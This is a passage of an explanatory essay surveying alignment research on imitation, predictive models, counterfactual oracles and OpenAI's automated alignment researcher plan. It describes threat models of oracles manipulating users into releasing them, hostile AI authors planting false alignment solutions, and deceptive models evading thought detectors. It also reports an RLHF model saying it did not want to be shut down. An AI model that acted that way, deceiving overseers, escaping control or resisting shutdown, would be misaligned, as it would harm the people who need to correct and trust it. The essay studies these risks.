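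He also expected AI to become useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. Systems would start by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes, well before they could double the pace of AI research. He conceded that this doesn't solve the problem, because if people can't solve alignment, it is fair to ask why AI systems would.

### Replies to item 32

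Yudkowsky ended his list by complaining that nobody else had written one like it. Hubinger found the complaint very unfair, and replied in a comment citing earlier writing, much of it his own, on almost every technical item. For item 32 he cited his 2020 overview, which suggested that if powerful AI needs to be an agent, it might become one by imitating humans, who are agents.

Another commenter replied that this passage misses the point of item 32, which is that a system that predicts human text at a human level must do something on a par with human thought to work out what people would say, and that this kind of thought is dangerous. The reply seems right. Hubinger was writing about whether imitation could be competitive, and his suggestion is more hopeful than Yudkowsky's item. In his version the agency comes from the human being copied, whereas in Yudkowsky's it belongs to the system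 doing the copying.

Christiano replied that it was "fairly plausible", but not at all obvious, that too much human thinking is hidden for a system to become powerful by imitating it. Five years of progress in language models had led him to give roughly even odds that imitating human thought would be economically competitive when AI transforms the world. He pointed out that developers can also use methods that fall between copying each step of someone's reasoning and rewarding only the final result.

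He added that AI systems might learn much of how to think by predicting people, even if language reveals too little of human thought to be useful, because prediction gives such rapid feedback. A model that predicts a 200-word proof gets 200 corrections, one for each word, while a model that has to find the proof and learns only whether it succeeded gets one.

Christiano also agreed with part of item 32. He thought that a system trained to imitate recordings of what people would do if they were trying to be nice would be more likely to imitate the physical process that produced the recordings than to learn a general habit of niceness. The recordings will contain mistakes, and a model of the process predicts those too. He and Yudkowsky both expected training to favour a system that models people from the outside, but they disagreed about how soon this becomes dangerous.

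In the comments, Christiano said that what matters is whether a misaligned optimizer appears before or after superhuman behaviour. He distinguished between a system that optimizes (searches for whatever achieves a goal) because it imitates people who do, and one that imitates people because it is optimizing for accurate predictions.

In the proof example, someone could ask the model to continue the mathematician's scrap paper. If the model finds the factorization by trying small cases, as people do on scrap paper, its optimization comes from imitating them. Someone could also give the model only the bare proof, and it would have to solve the problem silently to predict the next line. Christiano thought the first method worked much better with the language models of 2022. He took each stronger model of this kind as weak evidence that the dangerous transition would come later than one might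 have expected, and said Yudkowsky hadn't given much argument about when it would come.

### Kosoy's Bayesian argument

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, argued in the thread that the transition should come at some point. She assumed that the imitator works roughly like a Bayesian learner that favours simple hypotheses and excludes or penalizes those that take too much computation. To converge on exact imitation, such a learner usually needs the true process among its hypotheses, as in Cohen's theorems. Neural networks in 2022 were too small to contain anything like a brain, but larger ones might.

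Kosoy argued that a brain takes a very long description, so a hypothesis that simply describes one starts with a tiny probability. A cleverer learner could predict some features of the brain from everything else it knows about the world, including how evolution shaped brains. She thought a straightforward model of the whole world with brains in it would take too much computation to run, and would also need extra rules to connect that world to the data. She therefore worried that the hypotheses that do well would be agents themselves, with better reasoning methods than the training process that selects them.

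If a hypothesis of $L$ bits starts with a weight of about $2^{-L}$, and describing the brain takes 1,000 more bits than describing such an agent, the initial odds against the honest hypothesis are about $2^{1000}$ to one. Cohen had relied on the recordings to eliminate planners, because an unlimited planner would predict that people do drastic things. Kosoy's agent predicts the recordings at least as well as the brain does, so more recordings don't improve the honest hypothesis's odds.

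A reader restated the argument in less theoretical terms. A model might learn that people use a few reasoning strategies, such as deduction, analogy and visual memory, and then search for the one that best fits each situation. That could be simpler than learning why a particular person uses a given strategy. In the proof example, the model would search for the method that leads most plausibly to the next line, without ever representing how the mathematician came to think of squares.

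Another commenter objected that a network can do only a limited amount of computation for each answer. A learning method better than the one that trains the network might be simple to describe but too slow to run within that limit. Kosoy replied that emulating a brain already takes so much computation that adding an agent would require relatively little more.

She couldn't name a task at which the transition would happen, though she thought it very believable that the models of 2022 hadn't reached it. She also said she had worked out some of the ideas only that day. She gave a mechanism for item 32, which Yudkowsky hadn't done. The mechanism depends on how closely neural networks resemble her Bayesian learner, and nobody in the thread could measure that.

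### When prediction is harder than writing

The following spring, Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting human text can itself require more than human ability. GPTs are OpenAI's family of language models, and their basic training is to predict the next piece of text. He was answering people who thought that a model trained on human writing could become only as intelligent as the humans who wrote it.

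His simplest example is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as

$$8633,\ 89,\ 97$$

The person who wrote the list chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right sees 8633 first and has to factor it to predict 89. If the primes were hundreds of digits long, a computer could still write the list easily, but no known method would let an ordinary computer predict the primes from their product.

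Scientific papers pose a similar problem. Researchers run an experiment and write down what happened, whereas a model that predicts the results section has to predict the outcome of the experiment. People can also spend hours or days, with scrap paper to work on, producing text that the model must predict quickly. Yudkowsky guessed that GPT-4 had about 200 sequential steps to predict each token.

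He also argued that the ideal predictor could reproduce the mathematician's mistakes without being prone to them. If she sometimes writes $2n^2$ where she means $4n^2$, the predictor can predict when this is likely and would make the same mistake when imitating her. A convincing imitation of a person with ordinary abilities therefore puts no upper limit on the imitator's abilities.

Yudkowsky concluded that GPTs are trained on a task harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking as humans do. He didn't claim that GPT-4 was smarter than a person.

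Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* mostly accepted that predicting text can reward abilities beyond the human level, but several disliked Yudkowsky's argument for it. One reviewer said the essay moves from a safe claim, that GPTs train on a prediction task, to a contested one, that the trained models are predictors and not imitators. The same reviewer noted that the task of being human isn't capped at human ability either, since smarter people generally do better at it. Another commenter pointed out that one can also exceed human ability at calculating digits of pi and playing chess. Yudkowsky confirmed that this was the sense he intended.

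That makes the claim true but less alarming. It rules out a limit on capability that some people had been counting on, but it is little help in predicting how capable a particular model will become or what kind of thinking will get it there. The blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar distinction in reply to people who dismiss AI as mere prediction. At the level of description where an AI is a predictor of text, a person is a predictor of sensory data, and few would say that this describes how a person thinks.

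If Yudkowsky is right, Cohen's assumption that an imitation of researchers would be no smarter than the researchers themselves may be wrong. A system that imitates people very well may be capable of more than they are, but do only what they would do because its training rewards this.

### The rational subroutine

In January 2023, Yudkowsky made a narrower argument on Twitter, that anything able to simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning must contain the ability to do those things. Cohen and Hutter call this the rational subroutine argument. Their reconstruction includes a second step, which is that the subroutine will probably discover that taking control of humanity is the best way to achieve its ends, and will therefore do so.

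Critics of Yudkowsky's objection accept that an imitator may contain a subroutine for means-end reasoning, but say the objection confuses two kinds of such reasoning. People plan fairly well and somewhat lazily, whereas a perfect planner would use every resource it could reach. The critics argue that a model needs only the human kind of planning to predict people, and that anyone who thinks it needs the perfect kind has to explain why.

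Their other objection is that the subroutine returns a plan but does not carry it out. Like any planning program, it needs a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of what those actions would cause. If the goal is to manufacture computers and the actions are keystrokes that send emails, the subroutine returns a list of keystrokes, and no computers get built unless something presses the keys.

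In the proof example, the goal is to show that $n^4+4$ isn't prime, and the possible actions are steps of algebra. The subroutine returns "add and subtract $4n^2$", which the model uses to predict the mathematician's next line. The subroutine would threaten the outside world only if the model used it to plan what to write into the memory of the computer running the model. Cohen and Hutter see no reason imitating a human would ever involve that.

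This answers the argument as stated. It is less reassuring about systems whose output other software carries out, since an AI researcher working at a computer does take actions. If the imitation is good, its plans should still be human ones, so the answer again depends on how good the imitation is.

It also doesn't fully answer item 32. The rational subroutine does the reasoning that the model attributes to the mathematician, whereas the intelligence in item 32 works out who she is and what she will write. To address that second kind of reasoning, Cohen and Hutter have to rely on their reply to the attention-director argument, which is that something whose choices have only ever affected a prediction has no reason to think its choices affect the world.

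### Models that write their own scratch work

Item 32 is about systems trained entirely on human words, but the leading models are no longer trained that way. Since late 2024, developers have also trained them to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, using RL to reward correct answers. Much of the models' skill at mathematics, programming and research comes from this later stage.

A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* for a yearly retrospective called the question of what a pure text predictor could do "academic in 2024", because developers were adding so many other kinds of training. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) considered RL and self-play an unpredictable factor. The commenter thought existing models were so capable with natural data alone that a way to generate much better data would probably be enough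 to reach AGI.

A model trained to reason in writing can use the page as scrap paper, where it factors $2^4+4$, $3^4+4$ and $4^4+4$ and notices the squares before it states the proof. If a program can check the result, training can reinforce the reasoning that led to it, even though no mathematician recorded hers. Because models can produce the missing steps themselves, the absence of human thought from the data has limited capability less than item 32 might suggest. Christiano's methods, which fall between copying each step and rewarding only the result, also seem to be a good description of how developers proceeded.

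The reasoning is then no longer a copy of anyone's, though. How much of the imitation survives depends on the strength of the KL penalty that Cohen and colleagues criticized. Let $\pi_0$ be the predictive model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The policy that does best under both together is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the predictive model opens its proof with "Add and subtract $4n^2$" one time in 1,000, and that only this opening leads to a correct proof and a reward of 1. If $\beta$ is 1, the trained model opens that way about 0.3% of the time and still mostly imitates the authors it learned from. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it opens that way about 96% of the time. It is then much better at mathematics than those authors, but it no longer predicts well what they would have written.

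The written reasoning gives people something to inspect that they did not have in Yudkowsky's example. But a model's words may reveal only part of the computation behind them, as he says human words do. In item 27 of his list, he warns about using such evidence in training. Developers who penalize a model whenever a detector finds a bad thought are training it partly to have better thoughts and partly to have bad ones that the detector misses.

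## Predicting the work of future alignment researchers

Yudkowsky thought that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would make alignment manageable. Several researchers have proposed having an AI system guess what such a text would contain. A developer gives a language model the opening of a document, such as the title of an alignment paper with the name of a respected institute and a date ten years ahead. The model predicts the rest, and people read the prediction and use whatever is good in it.

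The plan assumes that the language model is a predictive model, one that estimates what text or data the world would produce and has no aim beyond accuracy. Giving it a context that leads it to predict something useful is called conditioning. Cohen's copies could do only what the people in his household knew how to do, but a predictive model could in principle write what people would think of after ten more years of work, if it could predict what they would learn in that time.

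### Oracles that nobody reads

The idea predates capable language models. An "oracle" is an AI system that can act only by answering questions, but its answers can still do harm, for example by persuading its users to release it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke looked for a design that would be safe even if at least one possible answer would get the oracle released and the oracle preferred release to anything else.

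One of their designs is the counterfactual oracle. Usually, people read its answer, but only after the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero. With some small probability, the answer stays hidden from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world, compares it with the prediction and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. Let $E$ be 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, let $F$ be the quantity in question, and let $o$ be the oracle's answer. One suitable reward is

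$$R = -E\,(F-o)^2$$

The oracle maximizes its expected reward by reporting the expected value of $F$ given that its answer is erased. Nobody reads an erased answer, so it can't influence $F$. The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned $0.7\times 6 + 0.6\times 6 = 7.8$ after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased instead of published, but not when they were published. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have scored better by forecasting 10.5, because publishing that forecast would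 have made the profit $0.7\times 6 + 0.6\times 10.5 = 10.5$.

The design restricts what people can ask. To ask whether a medical treatment works, for example, they must be ready to test it whenever an erasure occurs, because otherwise the oracle has nothing to predict. The discussion of *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* also did not settle whether the design prevents all manipulation or would make any other kind of AI safer.

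In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered prizes for questions that would be safe and useful to ask an oracle. Wei Dai won the prize for counterfactual oracles, according to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020). Dai proposed asking the oracle for the best posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, during a future period. If the oracle's answer was erased before anyone read it, researchers would carry on writing as usual, and an automatic system would compare the oracle's posts with those readers had rated highest. Dai thought this could speed up safety research considerably and would be safe, because the posts would resemble what the researchers would have written.

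Someone asked what would happen if another AI had written some of those posts to manipulate their readers. One answer was to predict a private forum inside a safety team. Another entrant saw a larger problem with using oracles one after another. A hostile AI could write a message for the last oracle to predict, and someone could pass it on to the oracle before that. Repeated along the chain, this could carry the message back from decades ahead. People could break the chain by putting away their oracles for $N$ days whenever an oracle that predicts $N$ days ahead had an erasure, but a hostile AI that arose within a single oracle's range could still get its message through.

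Dai also wondered whether it made sense to build a reward-seeking oracle and then restrain it, when developers could train a system directly on examples. Christiano had asked Armstrong something similar. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, concluded that a plain sequence predictor could replace the reward-seeking oracle in the counterfactual design. Language models are sequence predictors, although laboratories don't train them with erasures.

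### Simulated authors

The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by a writer who uses the name Janus, described a GPT model as something like a machine that runs whatever scene the text implies, rather than an author with opinions of its own. The characters in the scene can have aims that the machine lacks. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) took up Janus's claim that users can steer a pure predictor towards simulating agents with many different goals.

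Another writer, Jozdien, applied this view to alignment research in the same year. If a model can simulate a good alignment researcher, the user's main problem is finding a prompt that produces one. A commenter asked whether two prompts that seemed equally sensible would produce similar advice. If they didn't, the user would in effect be choosing the advice by choosing the prompt. The commenter also pointed out that a superhuman alignment researcher is unlike anyone in the training data, so the simulation might fail in ways that a human would not. Jozdien, drawing on limited experience with GPT-3, replied that larger models seemed to depend less on exact phrasing.

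*Thoughts on GPT-n* makes a more basic objection, that a simulated author is roughly limited to the intelligence of the smartest human in the training data. Even if the model understands physics better than anyone, its output will never show that understanding, because no author it learned from would have written it. On this view, a prompt such as "A solution to the alignment problem:" will never work. Putting a future date in the prompt is one way around this limit, because the model would then have to imitate authors who know more than today's.

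### What a date can do

Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. In this comparison, the camera is the whole process by which people write text and developers collect and filter it for training. To predict well, the model has to estimate things the camera never shows. For example, if the context contains a report that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure is probably in the ground today. Similarly, if the context shows a researcher starting a project and then the title page of the finished paper, the model has to estimate what happened in between.

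A developer can choose what a model observes but not the facts behind it, so a context can include a paper that claims to solve alignment without the solution being correct. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution. When they presented the same heading as a technical report from ARC, the research organization that Christiano founded, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution and listed what the report would cover. The new context changed what the document claimed, but gave no evidence that the model could solve the problem.

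Future dates were less effective. A related model often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Its classifications were also erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it again when dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that models of this kind mostly treated text from the future as fiction. Their paper originally included a future date as an example, but they removed it when further tests convinced them that the effect wasn't clearly real.

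If a model is prompted for a paper dated 2036 but treats it as the work of someone writing today, it will produce today's ideas or a parody. Hubinger and colleagues suggest two changes to training. Developers could present the training data in chronological order, so that the model always predicts text written later than anything it has seen. They could also label every training document with its true date and web address, then prompt the model with a 2036 date and the address of a reliable site. To rule out parody, they could add news coverage, signed endorsements by known researchers and a publication date other than 1 April to the prompt.

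They didn't decide whether it is better to predict the future or an imaginary present in which alignment research is further along. Researchers in the future will have had more time, but there will probably also be more powerful AI systems.

### Who wrote the paper

Suppose a developer asks for a brilliant alignment paper from 2036. The model has to estimate who will be writing the field's papers by then. Say that AI systems write them in 30% of the futures it considers and people write them in the other 70%. A brilliant paper appears with probability 0.2 if AI systems are writing and 0.01 if people are. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an AI wrote the brilliant paper:

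$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{brilliant}) = \frac{0.3\times 0.2}{0.3\times 0.2 + 0.7\times 0.01} = \frac{0.060}{0.067} \approx 0.90$$

These numbers are only illustrative, but Hubinger and colleagues consider this problem central. They explain it with chess, where an exceptionally strong game most likely came from two exceptional human players in 1990 but almost certainly from a computer by 2022. They also show GPT-3.5 ending an article about the future of AI with the sentence "This article was written by an AI writer." They caution that OpenAI had fine-tuned this model, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

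If an AI author were hostile, it might publish a false solution to alignment so that a model in the present would predict it and the model's users would act on it. This could happen even if the model were honest and much less intelligent than the author. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even though the researcher is only human.

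For planning purposes, they assume that reading such a prediction is always fatal. This seems too pessimistic for a weak model, which can include in its prediction only tricks it can work out itself. Even then, the usual reason for trusting an imitation no longer applies, because the person it was supposed to imitate isn't there.

The developer can add to the context that an earthquake destroyed the main chip factories and AI research stayed small for the next decade. Suppose this cuts the share of futures with AI authors from 30% to 2%:

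$$\frac{0.02\times 0.2}{0.02\times 0.2 + 0.98\times 0.01} = \frac{0.0040}{0.0138} \approx 0.29$$

That is much better than 0.90, but roughly one in three or four brilliant papers would still have an AI author. The benefit disappears if the developer asks for something harder. The table adds invented figures for an ordinary competent paper and for a full solution to alignment.

| Request | Chance from AI authors | Chance from human authors | AI-written, starting from 30% | AI-written, starting from 2% |
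|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent paper | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Brilliant paper | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Full solution | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.998 | 0.95 |

Both AIs and people are less likely to produce the full solution than the brilliant paper, but the drop is much larger for people. An AI is 20 times as likely as people to produce the brilliant paper and 1,000 times as likely to produce the full solution. The developer most wants the papers that people are least likely to write, which are also the strongest evidence of an AI author.

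The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a hostile superintelligence already exists in secret. Suppose the model gives this a probability of 0.001, and such an AI could fake anything the developer might put in the context. The innocent explanation requires an earthquake (probability perhaps 0.05) and then a brilliant human paper (0.01), for a combined probability of 0.0005, so the hidden AI is twice as likely. Adding unlikely precautions to the context makes the hidden AI even more likely by comparison. Hubinger and colleagues admit that no real AI could foresee every context exactly, which makes the innocent explanation somewhat more likely.

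They conclude that, without some remedy, the plan does not reduce the overall danger, because if the future is likely to contain hostile AIs, the model will predict what those AIs write. If hostile AIs are unlikely, predicting the future is safe but less necessary.

### Contexts with fewer AIs

The most direct remedy is to describe a world where nobody can build powerful AI. Hubinger and colleagues even suggest describing a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive, leaving them decades to work before anyone can build advanced computers again. The scenario doesn't have to be desirable, because the predicted researchers only have to find a solution that people in the real world can then try to carry out. The risk depends on the probability the model assigns to such a war. If it predicts international politics better than the developer and assigns the war almost no chance, a hidden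 AI may again be the more likely explanation for the research.

Developers could reduce the chance of a hidden AI by training only on text from years when one was less plausible and asking only about times up to the present. But they would lose recent data and any research from the future. They could also remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns that its camera records only people. But if any AI text gets through, training would not favor this rule. A hostile AI could also still persuade people to write what it wanted.

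Another context could make friendly AI authors more likely by describing a world where every major laboratory uses a safe method such as imitative amplification. But the developer would already need a good idea of which methods are safe. Hubinger and colleagues would therefore use this mainly as a backup, in case a context meant to exclude AI authors fails.

A developer could also accept that the author may be hostile and read only computer-checked proofs. Hubinger and colleagues reply that people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they want from a powerful AI.

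Splitting the work into many short predictions, each covering, say, one year of research on one part of the problem, leaves less time for an AI to appear. But the developer can't safely use the results of one prediction as the starting point for the next, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is itself a sign that an AI wrote it. For the same reason, Hubinger and colleagues doubt that amplification, which trains each model on the output of earlier ones, combines well with predictive models.

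Running more predictions can also raise the risk that at least one has a hostile AI as its author. If each prediction has an independent 2% chance of this, a developer should expect it in about one of every 50. But the chances may not be independent. If the model already assigns a probability near 0 or 1 to the future containing hostile AIs, either almost all the predictions are dangerous or almost none are, and running more of them adds little risk.

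Hubinger and colleagues also suggest asking predicted researchers for better ways to condition a model, since people are more likely to solve that problem than alignment as a whole. A developer shouldn't ask for more than the model can do. Prompting a model with the title of a paper that solves alignment won't give it the ability to write that paper, but will make it more likely to predict an AI author. Developers could try a series of increasingly ambitious contexts and stop when the results no longer improve.

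This last suggestion is the most convincing, because it doesn't require the developer to control what the model infers about an imaginary world. But it gives up much of the original hope, since the safest requests are for papers that people could soon write anyway.

### Predictions that come true because people read them

Predicted papers could have an effect like that of the forecast of 10.5 in the oracle experiment. If a laboratory reads a predicted paper from 2036 that recommends a training method, it may adopt the method, other researchers may follow, and the field may end up writing papers like the predicted one.

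Ordinary training doesn't show a model how to make predictions that affect what they predict, because its predictions have never influenced the text it learned from. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model might generalize by choosing predictions that come true because it made them. If it looks for the most accurate prediction, it will favour worlds that are easy to predict, and a world is easier to predict if the people in it are dead. Readers would refuse to bring about a future that looked terrible, but the model could choose a terrible future that looked good to them.

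One response is to use the counterfactual oracle again. People would promise to ignore the model's output if a random number generator produced a certain number, and the model's context would include a report that it had. The generator would have to be beyond anyone's control, because otherwise a hostile AI might have tampered with it. People in the imagined world might also read other predictors' guesses about what the ignored model would have written, which could cause problems too.

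An oracle that ignored every effect of its predictions would be ideal for safety. But Hudson and colleagues (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default, and say nobody knows how to make it more likely. The counterfactuals they know how to implement are also less safe than some they don't know how to implement. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer contexts with no powerful AI systems. This condition is stricter than excluding hostile authors, and so harder to meet.

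The predicted people may also notice that their context is strange. If a company uses a predicted interview with Bill Gates to run its business, the predicted Gates may realize from the questions how his answers will be used, and nobody knows how he would respond.

Christiano had raised a related problem, in which a predictor suspects that intelligent beings elsewhere control its data. A future hostile AI could give the model grounds for this suspicion by running many simulations of it. Hubinger and colleagues don't think any context would help, because everything in the context could also occur in a simulation. They want the model to have a fixed idea of its camera as the physical process that collected its training text, and expect that confirming this would take tools for examining the model's internals.

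### The limit of what people could do

Hubinger and colleagues limit the plan to AI that can do no more than some group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. If a developer requests work beyond that limit, an AI is almost certainly a better explanation for it than human researchers. They hope that the first models able to transform the world will fall below the limit, and that these models' predictions will help researchers align the next ones.

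The paper presents the ability to predict people more capable than any the model has seen as an advantage over imitation learning, which gives a model no reason to exceed the people it copies. The improvement need not be large. For example, the paper discusses predicting one researcher who is always well rested and in a good mood. Researchers differ a great deal between their best and worst days, so a long run of good days could be very useful, and a researcher being well rested is little evidence that a superintelligence is secretly involved.

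But the rest of the world also has to be careful. Training a powerful predictor is expensive, but trying a new prompt costs very little. A rival laboratory with a similar model could ask for research on making AI more capable, or for a solution so ambitious that its most likely author is a hostile AI. Even a member of the careful team might ask about their future great-grandchildren, or about share prices in the year they plan to retire, and get a manipulative answer.

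Hubinger and colleagues consider this one of the greatest difficulties with their plan. The careful laboratory would have to use its model quickly to reduce the danger substantially, for example by solving a major alignment problem or persuading other laboratories to slow down. But the more it asks for at once, the more likely the model is to predict text written by an AI instead of a human. The laboratory has to weigh that risk against the risk that someone less careful will build a dangerous system first.

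### Whether the model is still a predictor

This approach depends on the model actually being a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues claim that predictive models pose the easiest inner alignment problem of any approach they know that might be both safe and competitive. Hubinger's earlier argument for expecting deceptive models relied on the intended goal being complicated. A goal like "satisfy human preferences" takes a lot of information to specify, so training might instead produce a simpler model that has a short goal of its own and pretends to have the intended one. Prediction is a very simple goal to specify once a model understands the world, so a deceptive model would be little or no simpler than a real predictor.

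They add that training scores each prediction separately, which gives the model no direct reason to sacrifice accuracy now for some later advantage. Knowing that it is an AI in training also helps a model less with predicting text than with pleasing a human supervisor, so it would probably take longer to learn enough about its situation to deceive anyone.

The idea of a camera weakens this argument, because a model with a fixed, physical camera has to represent how its data was collected. A model that considers every process that could have produced the data may be simpler, but it is exposed to the simulation problem. A simple goal also doesn't settle Kosoy's worry that the best model for predicting people may contain an agent. Hubinger and colleagues recognize a version of this risk, in which a predictor might search for an algorithm to help with a hard problem and run one that has aims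 of its own. Unlike an aligned agent, a pure predictor has no reason to try to avoid this.

Developers also rarely leave a model as a pure predictor. They tune it with RL from human feedback, or RLHF, which rewards answers that people prefer. Hubinger and colleagues call the idea that the result is still a predictor, with a context built in, the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis". The mathematics partly supports them. In the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, set $\beta$ to 1 and let the reward be the logarithm of the probability that text $a$ has some property, such as being careful research. The predictive model $\pi_0$ is then simply weighted by that probability:

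$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\,P(\text{careful}\mid a)$$

By Bayes' rule, the tuned model is exactly the original predictor conditioned on the text being careful. If the original predictor was equally likely to write two papers, and one has a 0.9 chance of being careful and the other 0.3, the tuned model is three times as likely to write the first.

Real training may not reach this ideal policy, and most rewards don't correspond to such a clear property. A reward for helpfulness might select the context "this is a very helpful AI" or the context "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", since both would earn the same score. Training might also keep only the part of the model that plans on behalf of the helpful character, which would leave an agent. Hubinger and colleagues considered their hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

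The case for predicting the work of future alignment researchers looks weaker now than in January 2023. The guess then was that tuning mostly directed abilities the model already had from predicting text, but later models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning. A context that describes a human researcher in 2036 may still change how such a model writes, but it is much less clear that the model would then solve problems as that researcher would.

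### Christiano's doubts and Hudson's defence

Christiano said he was less excited than Hubinger about conditioning as a strategy. He accepted the copycat argument as a reason to think imitation safer than RLHF, but he didn't think supporters had this argument in mind, or that it was enough for their broader arguments. They seemed to expect RLHF to make deception more likely, and he didn't know of a precise argument for that. People sometimes cited an experiment in which a model tuned with RLHF said it didn't want to be shut down, but he didn't consider this reasonable evidence of a higher risk of deception.

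Rubi Hudson, who co-wrote the 2023 paper with four others, defended predictive models about a year later, when most of the co-authors had moved on to other work. Hudson argued that the models could be useful without having to predict strange imaginary worlds. A person could propose a plan, have the model predict what would happen, and judge the result. The model would only have to forecast better than people do, which is much easier than foreseeing a decade of science. Hudson also thought it sensible to start with a goal for the model that makes deception unlikely and then look for good uses, instead of choosing a useful goal and then trying to prevent deception.

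Hudson had been working on the problem of predictions that influence their own outcomes. The approach was to ask the model for a separate prediction for each way people might respond. For example, a laboratory considering a new training method would ask what would happen if it adopted the method and what would happen if it didn't. Hudson said this created new problems but was making progress on them.

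One critic thought laboratories would have to give up too much to use this approach. Suppose an ordinary model, tuned with RLHF for maximum usefulness, could make safety research ten times faster. If careful conditioning gets less out of each model, laboratories might have to wait two more generations for a model that helps as much. That model would be smarter and therefore more dangerous, and everyone would have to agree to wait for it. The critic did like the narrower idea of finding out whether models still behave like conditioned predictors after RL, and adjusting their training accordingly.

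Hudson mostly agreed about current models, but expected laboratories to build more powerful ones anyway and wanted to understand their dangers in advance. Hudson thought perhaps the greatest risk was that nobody would use predictive models for safety. Turning a strong predictor into an agent takes only some additional software to propose actions and evaluate their predicted results, so the laboratory that builds the best predictor could have a powerful agent at almost the same time.

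## OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, wanted an AI system that does good alignment research, whether or not it works as a human would. His plan differed from Cohen's proposal to run copies of people and from Hubinger and colleagues' proposal to predict what people would write. Leike set out the idea in March 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Sixteen months later, OpenAI assigned a team to it, set a four-year deadline and promised a fifth of the company's computing power.

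OpenAI's automated researcher did not have to resemble a person, so OpenAI could not argue that it would be safe because it copied someone who behaved well. Leike instead expected people to judge its research, with help from other AI systems, and OpenAI later added tests of the system itself.

### A minimal viable product

Leike's minimum viable product for alignment is an AI system that speeds up research on aligning more capable systems and is itself aligned well enough to be trusted with that work. He suspected that humans might be unable to find a permanent solution to alignment without help, but they could still build a system to help them look for one.

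The system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things at once. Leike also found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one. He asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of a million. The field had more projects than people to carry them out, and an automated researcher would let a laboratory make progress by spending money on computing power.

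Leike thought this system would also be easier to align than a general one. It could work without access to the open internet, and it would be useful even if it didn't reveal everything it knew. If people can recognize a good proposal, existing methods such as RLHF might be enough to train the system. If they can't, he argued, they will also fail to adopt good proposals from humans.

The plan still involved some imitation. Leike suggested that a model trained on the field's papers and online discussions should be good at proposing ideas. But this was only a starting point, and his argument did not require the model to keep imitating the people who wrote that material.

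The main drawback Leike named is that a system that can do empirical alignment research can probably also do research that makes AI more powerful. He expected AI research to be automated anyway and thought his plan might not change the pace. That is true, but if both kinds of research speed up by the same factor, alignment is no further ahead than before unless laboratories deliberately give it more of their computing power.

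The value of generating a million ideas also depends on how well a reviewer can tell the good ones from the bad. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is good, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the good ideas and one in 1,000 of the bad ones. Out of a million, the reviewer accepts 90 good ideas and about 1,000 bad ones, so only about 8% of the accepted ideas are good. If a second reviewer with the same error rates but independent mistakes then checked the accepted ideas, 81 good ideas and about one bad one would remain. But if both reviewers made the same mistakes on bad ideas, all of the roughly 1,000 bad ones would remain.

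In the online discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike doubted that unaided humans could reliably reject every bad proposal, but he was fairly optimistic that people with AI assistance could. He was much less concerned about overlooking good proposals, because more computing power could always produce more.

### From assistants to Superalignment

OpenAI adopted the plan as its strategy in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. The company planned to train AI systems with human feedback, then train systems to help people evaluate AI, and finally train systems to do alignment research.

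OpenAI already sold InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on people's ratings. People preferred its answers to those of an untuned model 100 times larger. The tuning took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 originally. InstructGPT still sometimes ignored simple instructions or made false statements. OpenAI didn't expect ratings alone to align AGI, because a rater who can't find the flaws in a scientific paper will end up rewarding a model for telling people what they want to hear.

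Its main remedy was recursive reward modelling, in which developers train models to help people judge the work of other models. A reader who doesn't know a book can judge a summary of it more quickly using a model's summaries of the chapters. In another experiment, a model wrote criticisms of its own answers, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. The criticisms helped even when other people had written the answers to be plausible but wrong.

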